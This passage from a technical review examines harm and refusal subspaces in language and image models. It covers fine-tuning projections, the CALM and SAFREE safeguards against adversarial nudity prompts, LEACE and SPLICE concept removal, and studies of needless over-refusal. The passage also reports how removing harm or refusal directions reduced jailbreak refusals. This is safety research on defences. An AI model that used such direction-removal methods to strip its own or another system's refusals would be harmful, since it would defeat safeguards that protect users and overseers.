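A companion experiment helps explain why. Ponkshe and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of each model on mathematics alone and another on harmful examples alone, and this time kept only the part of each update inside the subspace. The table shows the results for the leading quarter of the directions and for a random quarter. GPT-4o mini rated harmfulness from 1 to 5.

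| Model | Accuracy, before → after full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter | Harmfulness, before → after full update | Leading quarter | Random quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.13 → 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 2.80 → 4.07 | 3.29 | 3.05 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.50 | 1.55 → 2.09 | 1.80 | 1.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.61 → 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 1.47 → 2.16 | 1.71 | 1.50 |
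| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.74 → 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 1.30 → 2.12 | 1.56 | 1.40 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.20 → 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.74 → 3.41 | 2.34 | 1.91 |

Both kinds of update had about the same share of their squared length inside the subspace, but that share usually affected behaviour more than an equal share in random directions. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change to the weights in these directions has a large effect, whatever the model is learning. This is plausible, since alignment training teaches models to follow instructions as well as to refuse. However, in the three largest models, the leading directions raised harmfulness noticeably more than random ones did, while accuracy differed by only 0.01 between the two.

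Tests by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the trade-off isn't always proportional. Averaged over four tasks, Safe LoRA, which projects some layers' updates onto alignment directions, kept about 92% of LoRA's improvement but only 35% of its increase in unsafe responses.

None of this refutes harm subspaces estimated from hidden states, because Ponkshe and colleagues projected weight updates instead. A weight update determines both which inputs a layer responds to and what it adds to its output. Suppose an update is auᵀ + akᵀ, where u is the direction of useful inputs, k is the direction of harmful ones, and a is the vector added to the output in both cases. Projecting a out of the layer's output, as the study's formulas do, deletes both parts. Projecting k out of the input, the side GuardSpace works on, deletes only the harmful part if u and k are perpendicular. The subspaces Ponkshe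 and colleagues used were also large. A quarter of the directions in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix is 1,024, whereas ProFS removed two to ten directions per layer.

Ponkshe and colleagues also examined hidden states, comparing the dominant directions from mathematics prompts with those from two sets of harmful prompts. All three sets of directions overlapped more than chance would predict, and the two harmful sets did not consistently overlap most with each other. But dominant directions mostly reflect what varies most within each set. In the earlier example with politics and sport, topic is the leading direction in both the harmful and the harmless texts, so the overlap is complete even though the difference between their averages separates them perfectly.

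## What one fixed subspace misses and what it damages

A fixed harm subspace has to contain the directions that carry harm and exclude those that are important for harmless text. Coverage is the share of harmful content's representation that falls inside the subspace, and selectivity is how little an intervention changes harmless content. Adding directions to the subspace never lowers coverage, but the intervention then removes more from every harmless text that has a component along them. *Keep It CALM* (Park, Lee and Shim, 2026) measures this trade-off in image generators and proposes an alternative to a single subspace. Other researchers have worked out how to remove a property with the least possible damage.

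### Measuring coverage

Park and colleagues worked mainly with the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 (2022), which can turn a whole phrase into one 768-entry embedding. They used seven categories of harm: harassment, hate, illegal activity, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content and violence. ChatGPT supplied 30 terms for each, along with lists of harmless terms of similar size and wording for comparison. Nobody edited the harmful lists by hand, and they include "depression", "intimacy" and "autopsy", which are harmless in many contexts.

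For a set of embeddings x and a subspace with orthonormal basis V, coverage is

average of ‖Vᵀx‖² / ‖x‖²

In the earlier example with h = (2, 1), four fifths of the squared length lay along v, so the coverage was 0.8. To see whether a subspace extends to new kinds of harm, Park and colleagues left out one category, estimated a subspace from the other six, and computed

transfer ratio = coverage of the omitted category / coverage of the six

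The subspace covered the omitted category much less than the other six, and adding directions did not close the gap. If the subspace contains, for example, 45% of the squared length for the omitted category and 60% for the other six, the ratio of the two is 0.75. The ratios appear only in a chart.

The ratio probably makes transfer look worse than it is, because the denominator seems to use the same terms used to find the subspace. The six categories have 180 terms in total, so a subspace with 180 directions would cover those terms completely, whatever they were about. New terms from the same six categories would also score lower than the original terms. Comparing the omitted category with new terms from the other six would show how much of the gap is due to the change of category.

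### Do kinds of harm share directions?

Park and colleagues also compared subspaces with one another. They used groups of dog breeds as an example of a closely related family. The table uses the overlap measure introduced earlier, which is 1 for identical subspaces.

| Comparison | Harmful categories | Unrelated harmless categories | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same category, 5 terms in each sample | 0.342 | 0.372 | – |
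| Same category, 10 terms in each sample | 0.563 | 0.618 | – |
| Same category, 20 terms in each sample | 0.646 | 0.728 | – |
| Different categories | 0.028 | 0.021 | 0.076 |

Two lists of five terms for the same kind of harm give subspaces that are only about one third alike. Larger lists give more similar subspaces, but the result for lists of 20 is hard to interpret because the samples must overlap. Park and colleagues describe the two samples as having no terms in common, yet two samples of 20 from a list of 30 must share at least ten. Subspaces for harmful categories were no more stable than those for harmless ones at any list size.

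The bottom row is the paper's main evidence that harm has no common core. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by about 0.01, so the harmful categories overlap slightly more than chance. They overlap about as much as unrelated harmless categories do, and much less than dog breeds.

But this test can't detect a harm direction that all the terms share, because Park and colleagues subtracted each category's average before estimating its subspace. Suppose the first coordinate stands for harm, two sexual terms have the embeddings (1, 1, 0) and (1, −1, 0), and two violent terms have (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1). Subtracting each category's average leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) for the sexual terms and (0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, −1) for the violent ones. The two subspaces are perpendicular and their overlap is zero, even though all four terms had the same harm component. So the test shows that sexual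 terms differ from one another in other ways than violent terms do, but not whether both kinds differ from harmless terms in the same way.

The transfer test is more relevant to SAFREE, which builds its projector from the embeddings of the listed phrases. If a new kind of harm lies largely outside their span, SAFREE can't remove most of it.

### Harmless terms close to harm

To study selectivity, Park and colleagues collected harmless terms from subjects that border on harm: combat sports, historical conflict, action films, medical emergencies, and butchery and wildlife. They trained a linear classifier to separate harmful terms from ordinary ones such as "river", "pizza" and "teacher". It recognised 94.5% of the harmful terms left out of training, but it also labelled 27.0% of the borderline terms harmful, compared with 3.4% of the ordinary ones.

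Some of these errors are unavoidable. "Bleeding" is listed as harmful under self-harm and as harmless under medical emergencies, and "skinning" is also on both lists. The encoder gives an isolated term the same embedding every time, so no classifier could label both copies correctly. A full prompt provides more context, so error rates on prompts may differ from those on single terms.

The next test removed a subspace estimated from all seven categories and measured how much the embeddings changed. One measure was the cosine between each embedding and its original. The other was the share of each term's ten nearest neighbours in the encoder's vocabulary that remained neighbours, weighted by cosine. For example, if a term had only two neighbours, at cosines of 0.8 and 0.6, and kept only the closer one, its score would be 0.8/1.4 = 0.57.

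Harmful terms changed most, borderline terms less, and ordinary terms least. Removing more directions increased the damage to borderline terms and began to affect ordinary ones. The same order appeared in a T5 encoder and in the larger of the two encoders in SDXL (2023), although the amount of damage differed.

This matters because the harmful terms occupy many directions. Park and colleagues define effective rank as

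exp(−Σ pⱼ log pⱼ)

where pⱼ is the j-th direction's share of the total squared length after centring. Two directions with equal shares give 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4. A single category had an effective rank of around 22, and all seven together had 187.47.

Both effective ranks are near their largest possible values, since 30 centred vectors span at most 29 dimensions and 210 span at most 209. Any long list of different words may well spread out this much, so the effective rank of 210 harmless terms would be a useful comparison. The two figures are also inconsistent under the printed formula, which limits seven categories with an effective rank of 22 to a pooled rank of 160 (7 × 22, plus 6 for the differences between their averages). One of the figures may come from the usual definition of effective rank, which doesn't square the singular values and gives higher results.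 Even if the pooled rank were 160, removing most of what these terms represent would take many directions.

### One direction or 187

Shah and colleagues, in contrast, needed only one direction for 55 kinds of harm at nearly every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. They decomposed the weights of 55 classifiers, each trained to separate one kind of harm from harmless instructions, whereas Park and colleagues used a different model and decomposed the embeddings of the harmful terms themselves, which represent everything the encoder stores about each term.

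The four terms in the example above can produce both results. If each is paired with a harmless term that differs only in the first coordinate, as (1, 1, 0) does from (0, 1, 0), all four differences are (1, 0, 0), and one direction is enough to separate harmful from harmless. Centring the four harmful terms removes that direction and leaves two others with equal shares of the variance, so the effective rank is 2. With 30 such terms, each with its own meaning, the effective rank would be 29, and the differences would still lie along one direction.

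Harmful terms can therefore span many directions even if only a few directions separate them from harmless terms. Neither published figure shows how many directions that separation needs. Sharing the same harmless prompts probably made the 55 classifiers too similar, and the centred terms mostly reflect differences in subject.

The appropriate rank also depends on what a safeguard must remove. It could take very few dimensions to make "stabbing" indistinguishable from harmless terms along a shared direction, but many more to remove all of its meaning so that the picture network can't depict it.

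### Moving tokens towards a harmless counterpart

The alternative from Park and colleagues, CALM (Counterfactual Adaptive Local Modulation), uses pairs of harmful and harmless terms and chooses the relevant categories for each prompt. Belo, Soares and Guimaraes (2025), in *Keep Calm and Avoid Harmful Content*, gave the same name to a different method for language models. CALM for image generators works as follows:

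1. Pair each harmful term with a harmless one, such as "vandalism" with "mural painting" or "overdose" with "medicine".
2. For each pair, subtract the prompt's cosine with the harmless term from its cosine with the harmful one.
3. Combine these margins into one score per category, giving more weight to large margins. Keep up to three categories with positive scores, and leave the prompt unchanged if there are none.
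4. For each category kept, average the differences between its harmful and harmless embeddings and scale the result to length one. Call this direction q.
5. Move each token h that fails the condition q·h ≤ −0.05‖h‖ by the smallest distance that makes it pass.
6. During the first 30% of the denoising steps, also subtract the part of the prompt's effect on the predicted noise that points towards the harmful terms and away from their harmless partners.

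With one category, Step 5 replaces a failing token with

h′ = h − (q·h + 0.05‖h‖)q

For h = (2, 1) and q = (0.6, 0.8), the text edit gives about (0.73, −0.69), while ordinary projection removal gives (0.8, −0.6). The text edit is therefore close to projection removal along a mean-difference direction, but it pushes the component along that direction slightly past zero and does not change tokens that are already far enough on the harmless side.

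Park and colleagues say that CALM edits only the offending tokens, but Step 5 sets a strict condition for leaving a token unchanged. A random vector with 768 entries typically has a cosine within about 0.04 of zero with any given direction. An unrelated token that behaved like a random vector would still fail the condition about nine times in ten, and CALM would shift it by around 5% of its length. CALM might therefore slightly alter most of a prompt's tokens once it has selected a category.

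The category scores are also biased towards intervention. If a category had two pairs, with margins of 0.05 and −0.05, the formula would give a score of 0.012 instead of zero, and CALM would treat the category as relevant. CALM leaves a harmless prompt unedited only if the prompt is closer to the harmless terms overall. Some pairs may not help much in identifying harmless prompts, since "wrist cutting" and "wristwatch" are more similar in spelling than in meaning.

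Park and colleagues first compared three 16-dimensional edits to the embedding space. Removing one subspace for all harmful terms damaged harmless terms the most. Using the differences between harmful and harmless terms did less damage, and using only the differences for the relevant category did the least.

They then tested the full method on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table shows how often an automatic detector found nudity in images generated from three sets of adversarial prompts. FID measures how much images generated from ordinary captions differ from real photographs, so lower is better. UCE edits the model's weights, and SGF adds guidance based on reference images during denoising.

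| Method | Ring-A-Bell | UnlearnDiff | MMA-Diffusion | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.7% | 80.2% | 96.2% | 24.53 |
| SLD | 64.6% | 69.0% | 93.6% | 28.93 |
| UCE | 11.4% | 26.5% | 41.4% | 25.29 |
| SAFREE | 27.8% | 28.4% | 60.3% | 26.44 |
| SAFREE with SGF | 7.6% | 25.9% | 58.1% | 26.85 |
| CALM | 7.6% | 17.6% | 18.2% | 24.68 |

CALM had the lowest rate on all three sets, tying with SAFREE plus SGF on Ring-A-Bell, and hardly changed FID. Its largest gain was on MMA-Diffusion, where SAFREE had failed most often in its own tests. CALM also produced less nudity than SAFREE on four newer models, but the remaining rate varied widely. On Ring-A-Bell prompts, the rate fell from 62.0% to 19.0% in OmniGen2 (2025) and from 73.4% to 43.0% in FLUX.1 (2024).

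The evidence is thinner for other kinds of harm. On 379 I2P prompts, CALM reduced the average rate of harmful content from 37.8% to 15.9%, as measured by a vision-language model that checked for all seven categories. With a different model as judge, CALM did only about as well as SLD with SGF. In a separate test on 20 harm categories, with just ten pictures per category, the average rate was 11.5% with CALM, 20.5% with SAFREE and 32.0% with no safeguard.

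Park and colleagues also compared CALM with the category-selecting method from Xiang and colleagues. On Ring-A-Bell, 72.2% of prompts still produced nudity when SAFREE was combined with Xiang's method, compared with 27.8% for SAFREE alone. Choosing a single category can apparently reduce protection as well as restore it, at least in this implementation.

An ablation, which changes or removes one part of a method at a time, gives some idea of where CALM's advantage comes from. It used samples of 30 harmful prompts and averaged three trials. Higher numbers in the last column mean the pictures match the text more closely.

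| Version | Prompts producing nudity | Match with text |
|---|---|---|
| One subspace for all categories | 45.6% | 0.313 |
| CALM without the text edit | 28.9% | 0.299 |
| CALM without the noise edit | 10.0% | 0.274 |
| CALM with up to seven categories | 6.7% | 0.263 |
| CALM | 6.7% | 0.268 |

The fairest comparison with the single subspace is CALM without the noise edit, since both change only the text. This version of CALM had a rate of 10.0%, compared with 45.6% for the single subspace, a large difference even for a small test. But the single subspace kept the closest match with the text, so it may have been too weak at the setting used. Varying its strength would show whether it can reach 10% and how much damage that would do.

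Limiting the number of categories to three made almost no difference in this ablation, perhaps because the ablation used only harmful prompts and the limit is partly meant to protect harmless ones. For borderline prompts such as boxing matches and medical scenes, Park and colleagues present selected pictures, and their numerical tests of picture quality use ordinary captions. The evidence that CALM is selective on borderline prompts, where selectivity matters most, is therefore mainly embedding measurements and examples.

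With a quarter of the pairs, the nudity rate was 8.9%, compared with 10.0% for the full list on the same prompts. Lists from two other language models also worked, with rates of 12.2% and 21.3% on MMA-Diffusion. The subspaces in the earlier tests changed a lot with the terms sampled, but CALM uses averages of differences, which appear to be much more stable.

The group that designed CALM produced all these results and ran the diagnostics that motivate it. Park and colleagues recommend the method as one layer of protection and acknowledge that optimised attacks remain hard to stop, especially when the attacker knows the list of pairs.

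### Removing a property with the smallest change

CALM limits damage by choosing when and in which direction to intervene. Another approach is to calculate the smallest edit that hides a property. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues proved that no linear classifier can do better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average embedding.

One half of the proof uses the fact that, for the usual (convex) loss functions, a linear classifier's average loss on a class is at least as large as its loss on the class's average embedding. If all classes have the same average embedding, the classifier's output at that point is the same for every class, so it does no better than guessing. Conversely, if the averages differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to do better than guessing.

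Removing the component along the mean difference already makes two averages equal, so it is enough to block every linear classifier. LEACE finds the edit that does this with the smallest average squared change. For two classes, with mean difference δ, overall average m and covariance matrix Σ, it becomes

x′ = x − [w·(x − m)]δ,  where w = Σ⁻¹δ / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

The vector w points in the LDA direction, so LEACE uses that direction to measure how much to subtract, then subtracts that amount along the mean difference. This avoids the earlier problem, where removing the LDA direction itself left part of the harm gap in place.

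In the same example, LEACE and projection removal both make the class averages equal, but LEACE changes the embeddings less. Within each class, topic and harm have variance 1 and correlation 0.8, and the class averages differ by (0, 1). If we measure both coordinates from the overall average, projection removal turns (topic, harm) into (topic, 0). LEACE turns it into (topic, 0.8 × topic), keeping the part of harm that can be predicted from topic. With classes of equal size, the average squared change is 1.25 for projection removal and 0.61 for LEACE.

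Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE by using it to remove gender information from BERT's embeddings of short biographies. Afterwards, classifiers could no longer recover gender better than chance. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The typical gap between men and women in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084.

The theorem also implies that blocking linear classifiers takes far fewer directions than the rank of 187. Seven harm categories plus one harmless class have eight averages, and the differences among them span at most seven dimensions. Removing seven directions would therefore stop every linear classifier from telling the harm categories apart or separating them from the harmless class. A later nonlinear network could still recover the categories, though, and "stabbing" would keep most of its own meaning.

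LEACE doesn't solve the coverage problem either. It equalises the averages of the classes it was fitted on, and a new kind of harm may differ from harmless text along another direction. Completely removing information about harm can also be undesirable in a language model, because the model may need it to recognise and refuse harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, refused far fewer jailbreak prompts after Mohammad and Bayazıt removed a harm direction.

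### Protecting a chosen meaning

The smallest edit on average can still damage something important. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, therefore added a second condition to LEACE. Their method, SPLICE, takes a property to remove and another to protect. If δ is the mean difference for the unwanted property and t is that for the protected one, the matrix A that edits the centred embeddings must satisfy

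Aδ = 0 and At = t

Among the matrices that meet both conditions, SPLICE chooses the one with the smallest average squared change. No matrix meets both if δ and t point the same way, since it would have to remove and preserve the same direction.

For example, let δ = (0, 1) be the direction to remove and t = (1, 1) the direction to protect. Projection removal turns t into (1, 0), which loses half its squared length. SPLICE instead turns any (a, b) into (a, a), which removes δ and leaves t unchanged. But it also turns (3, 0) into (3, 3). Protecting one meaning can therefore greatly change another, a risk that Holstege and colleagues acknowledge.

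One experiment applied SPLICE to the final layer of three Llama models to remove gender stereotypes about professions while keeping factual gender, as in "waitress". For each score, the table shows the factor by which a one-unit increase multiplies the odds of "he" over "she". A value of 1 means no influence.

| Model | Edit | Stereotype score | Factual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | None | 3.59 | 15.71 |
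| Llama 2 7B (2023) | LEACE | 0.85 | 12.14 |
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | SPLICE | 0.79 | 24.27 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | None | 3.98 | 19.02 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | LEACE | 0.88 | 7.68 |
| Llama 3 8B (2024) | SPLICE | 0.82 | 13.43 |

Both methods nearly eliminate the influence of stereotypes, and SPLICE keeps more of the factual influence. SPLICE still changes the factual influence, which grew by half in Llama 2 7B and fell by 29% in Llama 3 8B. The guarantee covers the relationship between the embeddings and the protected property, but the model's output layer may use the embeddings differently.

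Holstege and colleagues also prove that the extra condition makes no difference if one trains a new linear classifier on the edited embeddings without regularisation (a penalty on large weights). Any two projections that remove the same directions then lead to the same predictions. The choice of projection matters when the rest of the model stays fixed, as it usually does when researchers edit a language model or a prompt. SPLICE sometimes fails in a model's middle layers, where many harm interventions operate.

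These two papers don't test either method on harm removal. SPLICE's experiment on toxic comments treated toxicity as the property to protect and language as the one to remove. For a harm subspace, one could protect medical or sporting vocabulary. This would work only for meanings someone had thought to list, and only if their directions differed enough from those for harm.

### Warranted and needless refusals

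Language models may also refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a request to analyse the sentiment of the sentence "How to kill a person?". In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), Maskey, Dras and Naseem examined whether such needless refusals have the same internal direction as warranted ones.

For each task, such as translation or sentiment analysis, they subtracted the average hidden state of answered harmless requests from that of refused ones. They did this separately for harmful requests and for harmless requests that the model had refused by mistake. They then calculated how much of each set of directions a single direction could capture:

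| Model | Warranted refusals | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 79.7% | 46.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B (2024) | 78.9% | 74.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B (2025) | 73.5% | 67.3% |

In Llama, warranted refusals mostly share a direction, while the direction of needless ones varies by task. The difference is much smaller in the other two models. The average directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.67 in Llama and 0.90 in Gemma, where they are nearly the same. Maskey and colleagues therefore treat the result for needless refusals as established only in Llama.

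Some of the variation between tasks may come from small samples. Of the 233 needless refusals in the larger Llama dataset, 155 came from one task, keyword identification, and most other tasks had fewer than 20. Averages of so few examples are noisy, which makes directions look more different than they are.

Removing the general refusal direction from Llama lowered needless refusals from 55% to 25%, but warranted refusals fell further, from 65% to 20%. An earlier method from the same group, which steers differently for each task, eliminated needless refusals and left warranted ones at 30%. This is a better result, but the model still lost more than half of its warranted refusals.

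These figures also depend on which refusals count as needless. Maskey and colleagues treat translating a question about how to make chlorine gas at home as a legitimate task, because they consider translation itself harmless. Someone who thought the model should refuse that request would label the examples differently and get different directions.

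## Implicit harm outside the directions found

Park and colleagues found that a subspace built from some kinds of openly harmful content covers other kinds less well. Implicit harm is even harder to cover because it comes from implication, context or combination, without requiring openly harmful words or images. For example, "You write well for someone from there" is insulting even though its words are polite. A subspace can miss such harm because implicit examples are rare in the data, because the method of choosing examples excludes them, or because the harm depends on two features that are harmless separately.

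### Too few implicit examples

Suppose 100 contrast pairs give difference vectors with two coordinates, one for explicit harm and one for implicit harm. The difference is (1, 0) in 95 pairs and (0, 1) in the other five. The first component from SVD without centring lies along the explicit axis and accounts for 95% of the total squared length. A rule that keeps components until they account for 95% therefore keeps only this one, which captures none of the implicit harm. The mean difference, (0.95, 0.05), is hardly better, since its direction captures only 0.3% of the squared length of an implicit difference.

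Keeping a second component would solve the problem here, but in real data that component may capture noise instead. Suppose the pairs also differ in topic by 0.25, with a random sign. Over 100 pairs, this adds 100 × 0.25² = 6.25 along a third axis, more than the 5 from implicit harm, so the second component now captures topic.

Balancing explicit and implicit examples in the dataset may not be enough, because implicit harm may change the hidden states less than explicit harm does. If there are 50 pairs of each kind, and the differences have length 1 for explicit harm and 0.5 for implicit harm, their squared lengths sum to 50 and 12.5. The explicit axis then still explains 80% of the total.

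Finding implicit examples can take a long search. In *Compositional Unalignment* (Lee, Shu and Xiong, 2026), a vision-language model, which reads both images and text, searched 122,218 everyday photographs for ones that would make an innocent question harmful. It wrote no question for 93.2% of them, and further checks rejected most of the 8,211 examples it did write, leaving only 710 photographs, or 0.58%. Because the checks were strict, 0.58% isn't an estimate of how common such harm is, but a dataset collected without a deliberate search would probably contain very little of it. Three quarters of the 710 concerned dangerous behaviour, and only 13 concerned hate.

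### Examples that the selection excludes

More data won't help if the procedure for making pairs can't produce an implicit example. The 2021 study of BERT made its pairs by masking words in toxic comments until a classifier's toxicity score fell below 0.25. If the classifier scores "You write well for someone from there" at 0.1, no words are masked. The comment and its supposedly harmless partner are then identical, so their difference is the zero vector.

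A row of zeros adds nothing to TᵀT. If 50 of 100 comments were implicit insults of this kind, the squared lengths would be 50 for explicit harm and 0 for implicit harm. The explicit axis would explain 100% of the variation but cover none of the harm in half of the comments. No choice of k would recover the implicit direction, because the matrix contains no data on it.

Other methods have similar filters. GLOSS keeps a direction only if enough of its top tokens are on a list of bad words, and the gradient-based method starts from single tokens whose removal greatly lowers a toxicity score. An insult that depends on the whole sentence may contain neither kind of token. Using only harmful requests that a model refuses also leaves out any harm that the model doesn't refuse.

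### Harm that depends on a combination

Some harm exists only when two harmless features occur together. Let the first coordinate be 1 if a person asks for a place to lie down, and the second be 1 if a picture shows a railway track. Of the four possible inputs, only (1, 1) is harmful. The three harmless inputs average (1/3, 1/3), so the harmful mean minus the harmless mean is (2/3, 2/3), which points along the sum of the two harmless features.

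The direction still detects the harm perfectly. Scaled to length one, it gives (1, 1) a score of 1.41 and the other inputs at most 0.71. Removing it works much less well, because projection turns (1, 1) into (0, 0), erasing both the request and the railway track. It also turns the harmless input (1, 0) into (0.5, −0.5), which halves its squared length.

There may be no harm direction when harm requires exactly one of two features, which is an exclusive-or pattern. Let the first coordinate be 1 if the patient is a child, and the second be 1 if the dose is a child's dose. The dose suits the patient in the harmless cases, (0, 0) and (1, 1). The harmful cases are (1, 0), a child with an adult's dose, and (0, 1), an adult with a dose that is too small. Both groups average (0.5, 0.5), so the mean difference is zero. The theorem behind LEACE then implies that, for the usual convex loss functions,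 no linear classifier has a lower average loss than a constant guess. A straight boundary can still classify three of the four cases correctly, but not all four.

If the network has already combined the features, however, a linear direction can separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. Suppose a later layer adds a third coordinate that is 1 only when both features are present. The direction (1, 1, −2) then gives both harmful cases a score of 1 and both harmless cases a score of 0. A layer can therefore have a linear direction for this kind of harm even if the layer before it had none.

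### A four-cell test with images and questions

Lee and colleagues studied real combinations with SIUO, a benchmark of 167 pairs of an image and a question. In one pair, a tired person says that a place looks beautiful and considers lying down for a sleep, and the image shows a railway track. For each pair, they also used substitutes for the image and the question, which gives four cells:

| | Original question | Substitute question |
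|---|---|---|
| Original image | harmful | harmless |
| Substitute image | harmless | harmless |

The two mixed cells each have two versions, so every pair yields one harmful input and five harmless ones. The full set has 1,002 inputs. The researchers estimated directions on half of the pairs and tested detection on the other half. They kept all six inputs from a pair in the same half so that a classifier could not score well by memorising a particular image or question.

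To see what a direction estimated from these cells contains, let h₀ be the average hidden state when both parts are substitutes. Let τ be the change that the original image causes on its own, ρ the change that the original question causes on its own, and ξ whatever extra change appears only when they occur together. The harmful average is then

h₀ + τ + ρ + ξ

Of the five harmless inputs, two contain the original image and two contain the original question, so their average is h₀ + (2/5)τ + (2/5)ρ. The mean difference is therefore

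ξ + (3/5)(τ + ρ)

It contains the interaction, but also three fifths of each harmless part. The railway track example is the special case where ξ is zero.

Subtracting both mixed cells from the harmful cell and adding back the cell with two substitutes cancels τ and ρ, leaving only the interaction. Lee and colleagues define this direction and explain why it matters, but their results don't include it.

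The main model was Qwen2.5-VL-7B (2025). It gave safe answers to only 26.3% of the benchmark, so the researchers first trained it to refuse harmful combinations. Training one version on 1,420 example answers raised the safe share to 69.5%. Another version, trained with reinforcement learning, reached about 60%. The first version's examples contrasted a refusal with a helpful answer about the same image, which is close to the contrast that the directions measure. A model without this training might separate these inputs less clearly.

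### Detection without control

The study compared nine estimators, most of them described earlier. Among the new ones, the mass-mean probe corrects the mean difference for the overall covariance of the data, much as LDA corrects it for variation within each class. INLP trains a linear classifier, projects out its direction and trains another, for four rounds. RePE subtracts the average from the per-pair differences and keeps the top four principal components, so it captures how those differences vary across pairs rather than what they share.

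As a causal test, Lee and colleagues removed each set of directions from the hidden states at layers 14 to 27 and checked whether the model still answered 80 harmful combinations safely. If a direction carried the decision to refuse, removing it should have produced fewer safe answers. There were two controls, one with four random directions and one with principal components 5 to 8, which have high variance but aren't the leading ones. An automatic coherence check rejected answers that were very short, repetitive or full of stray characters, because a judge may label gibberish unsafe. The table gives detection for the version trained on example answers, then the share of coherent answers and the change in safe answers, in percentage points, for both versions:

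| Directions | Detection (AUROC) | Examples: coherent | Examples: change | Reinforcement learning: coherent | Reinforcement learning: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four random directions | 0.678 | 95.4% | −10.5 | 95.6% | −9.8 |
| Mass-mean probe | 1.000 | 99.5% | −2.5 | 99.6% | −6.2 |
| INLP | 1.000 | 99.3% | −2.5 | 99.3% | −3.1 |
| LDA | 1.000 | 98.9% | −6.2 | 99.8% | −3.8 |
| Logistic regression | 1.000 | 98.8% | −7.5 | 99.8% | −4.4 |
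| Mean difference | 0.829 | 99.1% | −11.7 | 99.3% | −0.7 |
| PCA, components 1 to 4 | 0.804 | 89.8% | −24.1 | 90.5% | −2.5 |
| PCA, components 5 to 8 | 0.667 | 54.2% | −41 | 64.1% | −52.5 |
| LEACE | 0.865 | 5.5% | −26.3 | 12.4% | −31.4 |
| RePE | 0.805 | 40.4% | −45 | 21.7% | −48.2 |

Directions that detected harm perfectly had almost no effect on refusals. Removing the directions from the four best detectors reduced safe answers less than removing random directions did. Large drops in safe answers occurred mostly where the text became incoherent. Components 5 to 8 produced one of the largest drops, although they detected harm no better than random directions. Lee and colleagues conclude that recognising harmful combinations and refusing them are separate in these models.

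The detection scores are weaker evidence of recognition than they seem. A direction that detected only whether the question was the original would reach an AUROC of 0.80. It would rank the harmful input above the three harmless ones with a substitute question and tie with the other two, which gives (3 + 2 × ½)/5. The mean difference scores barely higher, at 0.829. Even a perfect score wouldn't require the interaction, because adding a cue for the original image to a cue for the original question gives the harmful input a score of 2 and every other input at most 1. The substitutes could easily have provided such cues, since the substitute questions were generic. The interaction direction would have been the right check, but it is missing.

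According to the paper, the effect of removing a direction depended on how much the hidden states varied along it, not on how well it detected harm. Removing a direction with little variance barely changes the hidden state, so removing the perfect detectors was a weak test of causation. Removing the mean difference is a fairer test, and it changed almost nothing in the version trained by reinforcement learning.

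With 80 questions and a starting rate of 76.2%, sampling error alone is about five points either way. The study's own results suggest considerable noise. Averaging the differences pair by pair should give the same direction as the mean difference, and the paper reports that it does. Yet removing the direction lowered the rate by 5.0 points with one method and 11.7 with the other. Deleting four random directions out of 3,584 lowered the rate by ten points, which is also hard to explain.

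The safety rate in the LEACE row calls for particular caution because it covers only the coherent answers, which were about four of 80 (5.5%). With two classes, LEACE subtracts a multiple of the mean difference. Removing that direction alone left 99.1% of the answers coherent, so the collapse in coherence under LEACE probably comes from extra directions or some other detail of the implementation. A second model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, showed the same overall pattern, but five of its reported changes in safety are identical to Qwen's, which looks like a copying error.

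### Toxicity without toxic words

A harmless prompt can also lead to harmful text. In experiments with Llama-2-7B by Ko and colleagues (2023), nearly a fifth of the non-toxic prompts did so. Measuring the prompt's component in a harm subspace may not reveal this risk, because the prompt itself contains no toxicity. Methods that check every new token can respond once toxic wording becomes likely, but they don't catch continuations that are harmful without being rude.

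Yu, Bulusu and colleagues (2025), in *From Directions to Cones*, looked for a toxicity direction using ToxiGen, a collection of 274,000 toxic and harmless statements about minority groups. Most of its toxic statements are implicit. The paper is mainly about truth, for which its method found up to five directions that each changed a model's answers. For toxicity, the researchers tried two candidates:

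- They removed the mean difference between toxic and harmless statements. The model stopped refusing outright but still wouldn't write toxic text.
- They removed a direction based on differences between the activations of two models, one of which produced toxic output. The text became unintelligible.

Neither candidate gave them a usable starting point, so they couldn't go on to look for several toxicity directions. This fits the idea that implicit hate is hard to capture, but the evidence is weak. The account is one paragraph long, gives no numbers and doesn't name the model. They also didn't compare the results with openly toxic text. The method may have been at fault, since it also failed to find a useful set of directions for sentiment in film reviews, a property that other researchers have represented linearly.

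### Rewording the prompts

High detection scores can come from vocabulary alone. Maruyama and Pace showed this using 39 checkpoints released from throughout the training of OLMo 3 7B (2025). At each checkpoint, they computed mean-difference directions for seven kinds of harm by comparing 1,000 harmful prompts per kind with ordinary instructions from Alpaca.

The directions separated new harmful prompts from harmless ones very well even before the model was trained. A network with random weights still gives different tokens different vectors, so words that are common only in the harmful prompts can be enough to separate the groups.

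The researchers then had a language model reword the test prompts without changing their meaning. For some kinds of harm, AUROC at early checkpoints fell from about 0.9 to between 0.6 and 0.8. It stayed close to 1 for violence and privacy even in the untrained network, so the rewording evidently hadn't removed every superficial cue.

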